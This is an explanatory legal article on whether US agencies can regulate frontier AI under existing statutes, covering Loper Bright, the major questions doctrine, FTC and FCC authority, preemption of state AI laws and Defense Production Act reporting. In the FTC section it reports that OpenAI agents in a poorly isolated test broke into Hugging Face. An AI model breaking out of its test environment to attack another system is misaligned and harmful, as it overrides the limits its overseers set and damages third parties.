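# Can US federal agencies regulate frontier AI under existing statutes?

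## How courts decide whether an agency has the power it claims

A US federal agency can regulate only where Congress has given it the power by statute, because the Constitution vests all federal legislative power in Congress. Any action an agency takes without statutory authority is void. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level yet built, so agencies that want to regulate them rely on older statutes on subjects such as consumer protection, civil rights, defense production and exports. Whether those statutes cover frontier models is a question of law, which courts ultimately decide.

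The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Under section 706, the reviewing court decides "all relevant questions of law". Judges must give an agency more leeway on its policy choices and findings of fact. Congress has exempted some statutes from this review, including the main export-control law.

### From a reasonable reading to the best reading

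For forty years courts shared the first of those tasks with the agencies. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act, the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. The judge first asked whether Congress had spoken directly to the precise question. If it had, that settled the matter. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. Later decisions justified this by presuming that Congress wanted agencies to resolve the ambiguities it left. *The End of the Chevron Era* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that federal courts have cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 opinions.

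The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case in which herring boat owners objected to paying for the observers that the National Marine Fisheries Service placed on board. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which gives questions of law to the courts and contains no rule of deference to agencies on those questions. He added that many ambiguities are probably drafting accidents, which are poor evidence that Congress meant to let an agency resolve them. He wrote that a statute has one best reading, the one a court would reach if no agency were involved, and that any other reading is not "permissible."

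*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance* (Bullock 2024) illustrates the change with *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Department of Energy*. A statute let the department set energy conservation standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied its standards to induction motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers sued, arguing that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower are too powerful to count as small. The court found the statute ambiguous on this point and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the regulation without having to decide whether a 3-horsepower motor is small.

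After Loper Bright, a judge would have to decide that question. The department might still win, but no longer just because its answer was one of several defensible ones. Bullock expected suits like the manufacturers' to succeed more often and agencies to become more reluctant to adopt contestable readings.

Congress can still leave a choice to an agency by telling it to define a term, fill in the details of a scheme, or regulate under a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The best reading of such a statute is that the agency has discretion. The court then sets the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. If Congress had told the Department of Energy to define "small electric motor" using its own policy judgment, the manufacturers would have had a much harder case. Bullock suggests the same approach for AI, with a law that gives the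 Department of Commerce discretion to define "frontier model".

*Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, by the law professors Hickman and Wildermuth, concludes that whether a court or an agency decides a question now depends on whether Congress delegated it to the agency, not on whether the statute is ambiguous. They would have courts apply the lighter review mainly to rules made under a specific grant, where Congress has told the agency to settle a particular matter. Courts would apply their full independent judgment to a rule that rests only on a general power to carry out a statute. This is a proposal, not settled law, but it matters for AI because an agency that extends an old statute to a new technology will seldom have a specific grant to rely on.

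Courts still give weight to an agency's view when they find it persuasive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), that weight depends on the agency's thoroughness, reasoning and consistency. The Supreme Court has noted that judges traditionally thought an agency's reading deserved the most respect when the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and then kept to it. An agency that first applies a statute from 1938 or 1950 to AI in the 2020s cannot claim respect on that basis. It can still inform the court about facts, such as what a given amount of computing power allows a model to do.

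Decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron also remain precedents, so the motor ruling should still stand. Because the majority relied on the APA rather than the Constitution, Congress could restore deference by law, either for all agencies or in a single AI statute. Bullock thought a law covering all agencies was unlikely, because most earlier attempts to codify Chevron had failed.

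### Major questions

A court can reject an agency's otherwise sound reading of a statute if the power the agency claims is very large. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency treated those words as authority to move the country's electricity supply away from coal. The dictionary definitions of the words might have allowed that reading, but under what is called the major questions doctrine, the Court refused to find so consequential a power in them without "clear congressional authorization". The Court has applied similar reasoning to a vaccine mandate for 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

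Under Loper Bright, a judge asks what the statute means, whatever the stakes. Under the major questions doctrine, a judge requires clear wording before finding that the statute grants a very large power. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has said that the doctrine makes a difference only where the government would win on an ordinary reading. Justice Amy Coney Barrett disagrees. She regards the doctrine as part of ordinary reading, because a sensible reader who knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress would expect Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself.

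Kavanaugh draws four considerations from the earlier cases for judging whether a statute grants a power clearly enough: whether the agency has discovered a new power in an old statute, how the agency interpreted that statute before, whether the subject falls within its usual work, and whether the statute's wording is oblique. The statute need not use any particular phrase. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers under a general power to set safety requirements for healthcare facilities, although the statute did not mention vaccines.

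### The tariff case and national security

The question of how far the doctrine applies to security measures came up in the Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. President Donald Trump used it to impose a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and further duties on imports from Canada, Mexico and China. The justices held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

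All six agreed on the textual argument. IEEPA lists nine verbs, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and doesn't mention duties or taxes. The government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. When Congress delegated tariff powers in other statutes, it used words like "duty" and set limits on rate, duration or procedure. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years.

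The six justices in the majority disagreed over whether they also needed the major questions doctrine. Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on it. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought it unnecessary because the tariffs failed on an ordinary reading of the text in context. Gorsuch replied that Kagan's use of context looked much like the doctrine itself. Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. They considered tariffs a traditional way to regulate imports and thought it made little sense to let a president ban all Chinese goods but not charge a one-dollar duty on them.

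The government had asked for exceptions to the doctrine for emergency statutes and for foreign affairs. Roberts rejected the first, quoting an earlier justice's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also saw no reason to relax the doctrine for tariffs on foreign-affairs grounds, because the government had conceded that the president has no peacetime tariff power of his own. He left open whether other powers that touch foreign relations might be treated differently. Gorsuch went a little further and accepted that the doctrine may have less force where the president and Congress hold overlapping powers, as they do over the armed forces. Kavanaugh would not apply it to foreign-affairs statutes at all, since Congress often writes these broadly on purpose.

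This matters for AI because the government can defend many measures on frontier models as protection against foreign adversaries. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) advises that challengers can now invoke the major questions doctrine against export restrictions and similar tools. However, only three justices joined the part of the opinion that relied on the doctrine, so that part does not bind lower courts as a holding. Three others did not rely on the doctrine because they object to it as a special demand for clarity, and the remaining three because they would not apply it to foreign affairs.

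A security-based AI measure would therefore probably have some sympathy from the three dissenters and need two more votes. Those could come from Kagan's group if the statute's words plainly fit the measure, or from the Roberts group if the measure draws on a power that the president holds independently. The majority's reasoning also leaves more room for a prohibition than for a charge. Kagan observed that the verbs and objects in IEEPA combine into 99 possible actions, and that all 98 besides the disputed one restrict or control foreign transactions without raising revenue. An order blocking a foreign buyer from acquiring a model would resemble those 98 more than a fee on every model sold abroad, which would raise revenue.

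### A license for large training runs

Suppose the Department of Commerce issued a rule requiring companies to get a license before starting any training run (the computation that produces a model) above a set size. Suppose it relied on an old defense statute that lets it "set reasonable conditions on industrial production needed for national defense". Both the rule and the statute are invented.

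Under Chevron, Commerce would have had to show only that "conditions on industrial production" is ambiguous and that a licensing requirement is a reasonable interpretation of it. Under Loper Bright, the judge decides whether the phrase, read in context, covers a requirement to get permission before training a model. That means deciding whether training a model is "production" and whether a "condition" on an activity can include a ban on starting it. If Congress used the word "license" in neighboring statutes whenever it wanted licensing, its absence here would count against Commerce, much as the absence of "duty" counted against the tariffs. The word "reasonable" gives Commerce some discretion over which conditions to set, but the court decides whether licensing is among the conditions available, because that question concerns the limits of Commerce's power.

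If Commerce wins on this point, its opponents would turn to the major questions doctrine, where the rule looks weak. The rule would give one department control over who may build the most capable AI systems, under general language that Congress wrote with factories in mind and that nobody had used this way before. Commerce's position would be weaker still if Congress had considered licensing bills and repeatedly failed to pass them, because the Court in *West Virginia v. EPA* counted such a record against the agency. Commerce's best argument would be its expertise, since it already licenses exports of sensitive technology. But export licensing concerns what leaves the country, and this rule would cover an American company training a model in an American data center for American customers. That makes the rule hard to present as a foreign-affairs measure, even to a judge who accepts Kavanaugh's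 exception.

If Congress passed a statute telling Commerce to license training runs and set the size threshold, Commerce would have express authority to do both. A court would review only whether the threshold fell within the discretion Congress granted and whether Commerce had a reasoned basis for it. Licensing might still face free-speech objections, but those would concern the Constitution, not Commerce's statutory authority.

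### How exposed AI rules are

At the oral argument in Loper Bright in January 2024, Kagan used AI as an example of what the end of Chevron would put at risk, and she returned to it in her dissent. Bullock gives two reasons why the example is apt. First, courts used to defer most on technical subjects that change quickly, and AI fits that description unusually well, since models often show capabilities that their developers did not expect. Second, statutes older than the technology are bound to have gaps, which Chevron let agencies fill. Brookings' *As technology races forward the ability to deal with it* objects that judges without expertise now take the place of agencies that Congress created for their expertise. Roberts answered this concern by arguing that courts handled technical statutes before Chevron was decided in 1984 and can still draw on the agency's knowledge.

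Others expect *Loper Bright* to change little. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, noted that the Supreme Court had not relied on Chevron since 2016 and that old rulings remain in force, so the effects would take years to appear and might be smaller than forecast. The law professor Anuj Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, calls the decision mainly a statement of principle. He argues that judges can weigh the same considerations as before within a tidier structure, and that agencies and courts still have the same expertise and resources. Mila Sohoni, in *Lessons from the End of Chevron*, expects that some of the authority agencies used to get through judicial deference will now come from delegation by Congress.

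Ball's Supreme Court figure probably understates the change, because lower courts kept applying Chevron until the end. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* therefore predicts a much greater effect in lower courts than at the Supreme Court. The case for modest change is also stronger for administrative law as a whole than for frontier AI, because established fields have decades of Chevron-era rulings to preserve and many express grants of discretion. Frontier AI has no such rulings, and Congress has not yet told any agency to define a frontier model.

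The licensing rule above would have been in serious trouble even in 2023, before *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, because *West Virginia v. EPA* was already law. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) warned that the Court might use the doctrine against any AI regulation by Congress or the White House. That warning was too broad about Congress, which can satisfy the doctrine by writing clearly. *Loper Bright* probably matters most for mid-sized rules, such as a disputed definition or a reporting threshold, where the stakes are too low for the major questions doctrine and the statute can be read either way.

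Ball thinks the decision was correct but worries more about how agencies will respond to it. Agencies can avoid formal rules and rely on guidance, recommendations and private requests. If an official emails a developer to suggest delaying a release until after an election, there is no rule for a court to interpret, and Ball thinks only the developer would have standing to sue.

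## What consumer, civil-rights and telephone laws reach

Most federal enforcement against AI companies so far has relied on general laws. A company that lies to customers about its chatbot breaks the same law as one that lies about any other product, and a bank that rejects loan applicants because of their race is liable whether a loan officer or an algorithm made the choice. An agency needs no special power over AI to act in such cases. A law against misleading or injuring people is a weaker basis for telling a developer how to test a model or when it may release one, because those requirements would apply before the model had misled or injured anyone.

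### The 2023 joint statement

On April 25, 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) published a joint statement on bias in automated systems. Its main claim, quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023), was that existing "legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems". "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books", said Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, in the CFPB's announcement.

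Agencies need no new power to apply these laws to AI because the laws define a violation by what someone does to a person, whatever tool they use. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. In May 2022 the CFPB advised that a lender can't avoid this requirement by saying its algorithm is too complex to explain. The CFPB was declining to create an exception, which is much easier to defend after *Loper Bright* than reading an ambiguous term broadly.

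Most of these duties fall on the lender or employer that uses a system, and it is harder to hold the supplier liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens applications for employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of the work of rejecting applicants to it. That theory would apply less readily to a frontier developer that sells general access to a model and takes no part in hiring.

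Little of the agencies' guidance has survived. The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025. That April, President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact liability, which covers practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, even unintentionally. Much of the concern about biased algorithms depends on that theory. The EEOC then closed its pending disparate-impact charges, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the theory from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including two, on digital marketers and abusive conduct, that it had cited when announcing the joint statement.

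The statutes have not changed. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so job applicants can still sue over it. Lenders must still explain rejections. A later administration could resume enforcement without new legislation. The FTC has kept the statement's basic position under a Republican chair, Andrew Ferguson, although it has changed which cases it considers worth bringing.

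One project from the CFPB's 2023 announcement did lead to a rule on models themselves. In 2010 Congress told financial regulators to set quality standards for the automated models that estimate home values, and to cover any other factor they found "appropriate". In 2024 six agencies used that last clause to require mortgage lenders to adopt nondiscrimination safeguards for these models. They could do so because Congress had named the type of model and left the details to them, which it has not done for frontier models.

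### Section 5 and how the FTC enforces it

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of old statutes that might apply to frontier AI, sets out the two tests. A practice is deceptive if it involves a representation, omission or practice that is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. A practice is unfair only if it meets all three of these conditions:

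1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC mostly applies these tests to one company at a time. It files a complaint before its own administrative judge or asks a federal court for an injunction, and most companies settle. The resulting order binds only that company. To bind an industry, the FTC must usually write a rule under a 1975 law that requires more than the APA does, including evidence that the practice is prevalent, an advance notice, an opportunity for a hearing and, for expensive rules, an early economic analysis. Bode and Masnick, of the blog Techdirt, report that a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click to cancel" rule on subscriptions in July 2025, before it could take effect, because the FTC had skipped the early economic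 analysis. A rule on AI safety would have to follow the same procedure and would probably take years.

The FTC also has limited power to obtain money. For decades it recovered consumers' losses under a provision that lets it seek a "permanent injunction". In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision does not authorize such awards. The FTC can still get refunds if a company broke one of its rules. Otherwise it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Civil penalties usually require a breach of a rule or an earlier order. A developer whose first offense is a new kind of safety failure would therefore mostly risk an order about its future conduct.

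The AI cases range from ordinary false advertising to something close to product regulation. In August 2023 the FTC sued Automators, alleging that the company had exaggerated what its AI tools could do for customers. That December the agency settled an unfairness case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use such systems for surveillance for five years. Both cases concerned what a company told the public or did to it.

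In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a function that generated customer reviews from a few words of input. The FTC argued that by supplying this function, Rytr gave users the means to deceive shoppers, and its order barred the company from offering it. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury and that penalizing a developer because others might misuse a multipurpose tool stretches the agency's authority. As chair, he had the order vacated at the end of 2025, and the FTC concluded that the original action had not met the requirements of Section 5.

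No court reviewed either the order or the reversal. The think tank TechFreedom found no FTC consumer case involving AI that appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits (*Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments*, 2026). The settlements are evidence of what companies will accept, but only weak evidence of what Section 5 means.

### Could releasing a dangerous model be "unfair"?

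LawAI suggests that the FTC could build up something like a licensing regime for AI one case at a time, if courts accepted that releasing a model without following safety best practices is unfair. The argument starts from the FTC's work on data security. No general federal statute required companies to protect customer data, so the FTC argued in a series of lawsuits that failing to take reasonable precautions was unfair. Most defendants settled and accepted specific practices and outside audits. Some had to delete models they had developed with illegally collected data.

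A commercial release is plainly a practice in commerce. It is harder to show that the release *causes* the injury, because the harm usually also depends on a criminal's choice to misuse the model. Courts have sometimes found companies liable despite such a choice. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court held a company liable for fraudulent checks that customers had created with its online service, because it had kept issuing checks without proper verification despite mounting complaints. A developer that knew thieves were using its model to empty bank accounts would be in a similar position. A developer that had merely released a capable model, with many lawful uses and no record of abuse, could cite Ferguson's reasoning in Rytr.

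The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle for frontier AI. The FTC can act before anyone is hurt, but even worried researchers consider many of the worst risks improbable for any single release. The FTC once argued that a large enough potential injury could make up for a low probability. In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court doubted this in *LabMD v. FTC*, a data-security case, writing that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. That ruling was preliminary, but the ordinary meaning of "likely" supports it.

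The second condition is easy to meet because people who have never used the model can hardly avoid being harmed by it. On the third, a developer would point to the model's other benefits. The FTC's best answer would be to weigh the benefits of leaving out the safeguard, rather than those of the whole model. If an inexpensive filter would have blocked the fraud and barely affected ordinary users, the model's general usefulness doesn't justify omitting the filter.

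Even if the FTC won a case, it would still have to write an enforceable order. In its 2018 *LabMD* decision, the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order that required a "reasonable" data-security program, because a court could not tell what would violate it. An order to follow "AI safety best practices" might fail for the same reason, so the FTC would have to specify tests or safeguards. The more its orders amounted to a general system for approving models, the more they would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine. LawAI concedes that commentators consider Section 5 an "awkward tool" for national-security risks such as weapons development.

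The theory therefore works best against a developer that knows of a particular flaw, has a practical fix and releases the model anyway, and ordinary people lose money as a result. It works badly for a rare catastrophe, which many supporters of frontier regulation worry about most.

Deception is a simpler basis for action because developers make so many public promises, though it is less useful against a company that promises little. If a company says that it tests models in a certain way before release and then doesn't, the FTC has to prove only that the promise was material and likely to mislead, not that the release was dangerous. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC could also enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September 2026.

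The FTC is now investigating both kinds of claim. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in a poorly isolated test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On October 14, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The marketing documents would help with a deception case and the incident records with an unfairness case, though an unreleased model's attack on another company differs from the usual injury to consumers.

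Ferguson has said that this is not the time for new laws and that a company cannot blame a tool for doing what the company told it to do. Without suing or alleging wrongdoing, the FTC can use Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to demand confidential business information for an industry study. LawAI thinks this power could help the government keep track of frontier development. But the FTC cannot use a study to order anyone to change a model.

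### Cloned voices and political ads

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 bans many calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices, including clones of real people, are "artificial". It also refused to exempt AI systems that converse like a live agent. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. The ruling applies to callers, whom the TCPA already regulated, and puts no duty on the companies that build voice models.

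A few weeks earlier, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters had received calls in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had carried them, settled for $1 million. Kramer had violated a law against falsifying caller ID with intent to cause harm, and Lingo had broken rules on verifying caller ID. Neither penalty depended on the ruling about voices, and both would have been available if a person had imitated Biden.

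The FCC's ability to fine companies has since become more secure. Bode reports that the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in June 2026 for the FCC in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling customers' location data. The companies had argued that the FCC's procedure denied them a jury trial. The decision helps the FCC punish conduct that a statute already covers, but it does not expand the list of companies the FCC regulates.

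In July 2024, the FCC proposed going further with political advertising. Under the proposal, described in Pillsbury's *FCC Artificial Intelligence Political Advertising Disclosure Requirements*, broadcasters would have had to disclose AI-generated content in candidate and issue ads, both on air and in their public political files. The commissioners voted 3–2 on party lines to seek comment. The FCC relied on its power to license broadcasters in the public interest and on existing rules about disclosing who pays for an ad.

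Opponents replied that Congress had given authority over campaign advertising to the Federal Election Commission, whose chair warned the FCC that it was intruding. They also objected that the rule would cover ads on television and radio but not the same ads online, where the FCC has no comparable authority. Brendan Carr, one of the two Republican commissioners who voted no, called the plan "a recipe for chaos", according to TV Tech's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*. The FCC had not adopted the rule when Carr became chair in January 2025, and the proposal did not advance after that.

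The FCC had a better case for regulating cloned voices in calls than for requiring disclosure of AI in broadcast advertisements. The TCPA covers "artificial" voices, so the only question was whether a cloned voice is one. Broadcasting law has no comparable term for how an advertisement is made, so the FCC would have had to base a disclosure rule on its general powers, on a subject where another agency had a stronger claim to authority.

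### The FCC's readings in court

Even the FCC's ruling on cloned voices does not bind every court. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, decided in June 2025, a medical practice sued over faxed advertisements. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled that the TCPA does not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial court considered itself bound by that ruling. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the trial court was not bound, and that trial courts in private lawsuits must interpret the TCPA for themselves, giving the FCC's view appropriate respect. In July 2025, federal courts applying that decision disagreed on whether a provision on unwanted "telephone calls" covers text messages. A court in Illinois held that it does not, while one in Oregon held that it does.

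A defendant in a voice-cloning case can therefore ask the judge to ignore the FCC's 2024 ruling, but would probably still lose. The FCC's reading is the most natural one, because a computer-generated voice is "artificial" in the everyday sense of the word and Congress did not limit the term to the equipment available in 1991.

The FCC lost a much larger case in January 2025, when the Sixth Circuit struck down its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Under the Communications Act of 1934, as amended, the FCC can regulate a "telecommunications service" much like a telephone company but has little power over an "information service". The FCC had switched its classification of broadband between the two several times, and courts had accepted both classifications under *Chevron*. The Sixth Circuit decided the question itself and held that broadband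 is an information service. If the FCC cannot treat broadband providers as telecommunications providers, it has an even weaker claim over a company whose model answers questions sent over broadband.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

These limits became important when Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed both agencies to act against state AI laws. The FTC was to explain when Section 5 preempts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FCC was to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot expand an agency's statutory authority, so both agencies had to find the power in existing law.

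The FTC published a proposal on July 1, 2026, after a 2–0 vote and almost four months after its deadline. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have told users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to do what users ask. On this view, a company deceives users if it secretly steers a system toward some other goal. The FTC argues that complying with state law does not excuse the deception, so Section 5 overrides a state law that compels such steering. Its main example was Colorado's AI law, which it feared would push developers to alter outputs to avoid liability for discrimination.

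The law firm Steptoe observes in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* that the proposed statement extends deception law from claims about AI products to the design of the models. This theory is ambitious for an agency that had vacated the Rytr order as overreach six months earlier. It also depends on a disputed assumption about what users expect. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb is pursuing a goal its user did not request, yet few users would feel deceived.

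A more basic weakness of the preemption argument is that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law. A state law therefore gives way only if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the federal one. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by prominently telling users how it steers its model, so in most cases a company could comply with the state law and disclose that it does so. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to comply with both, and it considered the obstruction argument weaker still. The FTC's argument would be strongest against a state law that required steering and forbade disclosing it.

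Publishing a final statement would not solve this. TechFreedom points out that it would effectively be an interpretive rule, which explains the agency's view of the law and cannot add to it. Even before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court refused in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) to defer to an agency's bare conclusion that federal law preempted state law. The FTC could argue preemption in a lawsuit, but the court would decide. As of late November 2026, the statement was still a proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had replaced its law with a milder one in May, before any court ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Federal pressure may have influenced that change without any finding that the FTC was right.

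The FCC has a narrow express power to preempt state law. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets it override state rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service. In September 2025, before the executive order, the FCC asked whether state AI laws might do this, and PYMNTS reports that industry groups urged it to say yes. More than twenty state attorneys general answered that their laws, such as those on rent-setting software and consumer scams, were not "remotely related" to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Regulatory Oversight reports that FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez called the agency's power to preempt such laws "dubious at best".

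The attorneys general have the better argument. A state law about how a developer tests or reports on a chatbot does not prohibit anyone from offering phone service, though industry could perhaps use Section 253 against a law that stopped a carrier from running its network with AI. A federal appeals court also held in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the FCC could not bar states from regulating broadband where the agency had given up its own authority to do so. A national disclosure standard for AI models would face the same objection, because the FCC would have to show that it can regulate developers before it could override state rules for them. Carr told Congress only that the FCC would "initiate a proceeding" and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported.

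## Demanding reports and testing models: the Defense Production Act and the AI Safety Institute

Consumer and telephone laws mostly apply after a company has misled or injured someone. To find out what a model can do before it is released, the government needs information that only the developer has. Federal agencies have tried to get it by demanding reports under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president direct, fund and survey industry for national defense, and by asking developers to let the government test their models.

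### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included evading human control and helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

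Companies had to report three kinds of information on a continuing basis:

1. Current and planned training, and the measures protecting it from attack.
2. Who owns and holds the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy), and how the company protects them.
3. The results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behavior, and what the company did in response.

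Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

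The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls and defense-industry surveys, sent companies a first mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). A company planning a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months would have to notify BIS by email every quarter. The company would then have 30 days to answer questions from BIS and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The questions would have to cover the three subjects above but could go beyond them. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

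In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule.

### The legal case for demanding reports

The revocation did not change section 705 of the DPA, on which BIS had relied, so a later president could try the same thing again. The argument that section 705 allows it has three premises:

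1. Frontier models bear on the "national defense" as the DPA defines it.
2. Section 705 lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the DPA.
3. Continuing reports on training, security and safety tests are information of that kind.

The DPA defines "national defense" broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, space, "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" and directly related activities. BIS argued that the government needed to know whether frontier models would be available, reliable and hard to sabotage, because makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would soon build them into their products. BIS also wanted to prepare defense companies for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

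Critics replied that the DPA concerns production, and that Biden was using it to supervise an industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, told BIS that the government should not use the law for purposes unrelated to defense production. Bullock answers that presidents of both parties have done so for decades, for example to supply California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that this kind of history shows a wartime law turning into a general tool of economic intervention.

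Past practice alone would not settle the question after *Loper Bright*. Better evidence for the government is that Congress widened the definition of "national defense," adding emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. A model that can find and exploit flaws in power grid software plainly bears on protecting infrastructure. The definition would still limit what BIS could ask, because it would not cover a model that just gives shoppers bad advice.

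Section 705 does not require an emergency, which answers a second objection, that the DPA is an emergency law and there was no emergency. The section lets the president require reports and records from "any person" as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Elsewhere in the DPA, Congress did attach consequences to a declared emergency, such as letting the president skip notices to Congress about large loans, so the lack of any such language in section 705 helps the government. The phrase "in his discretion" is also the kind of express grant that courts must respect under *Loper Bright*.

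That discretion covers only information that serves the "enforcement or the administration" of the DPA. BIS could easily meet this test when it asked whether the country needed to subsidize a certain kind of model, since the DPA funds subsidies. It had a harder case for collecting safety results to make models safer for everyone, because the DPA gives no agency a general power to do that. To justify collecting those results, BIS would have to rely mainly on the clause about industry studies.

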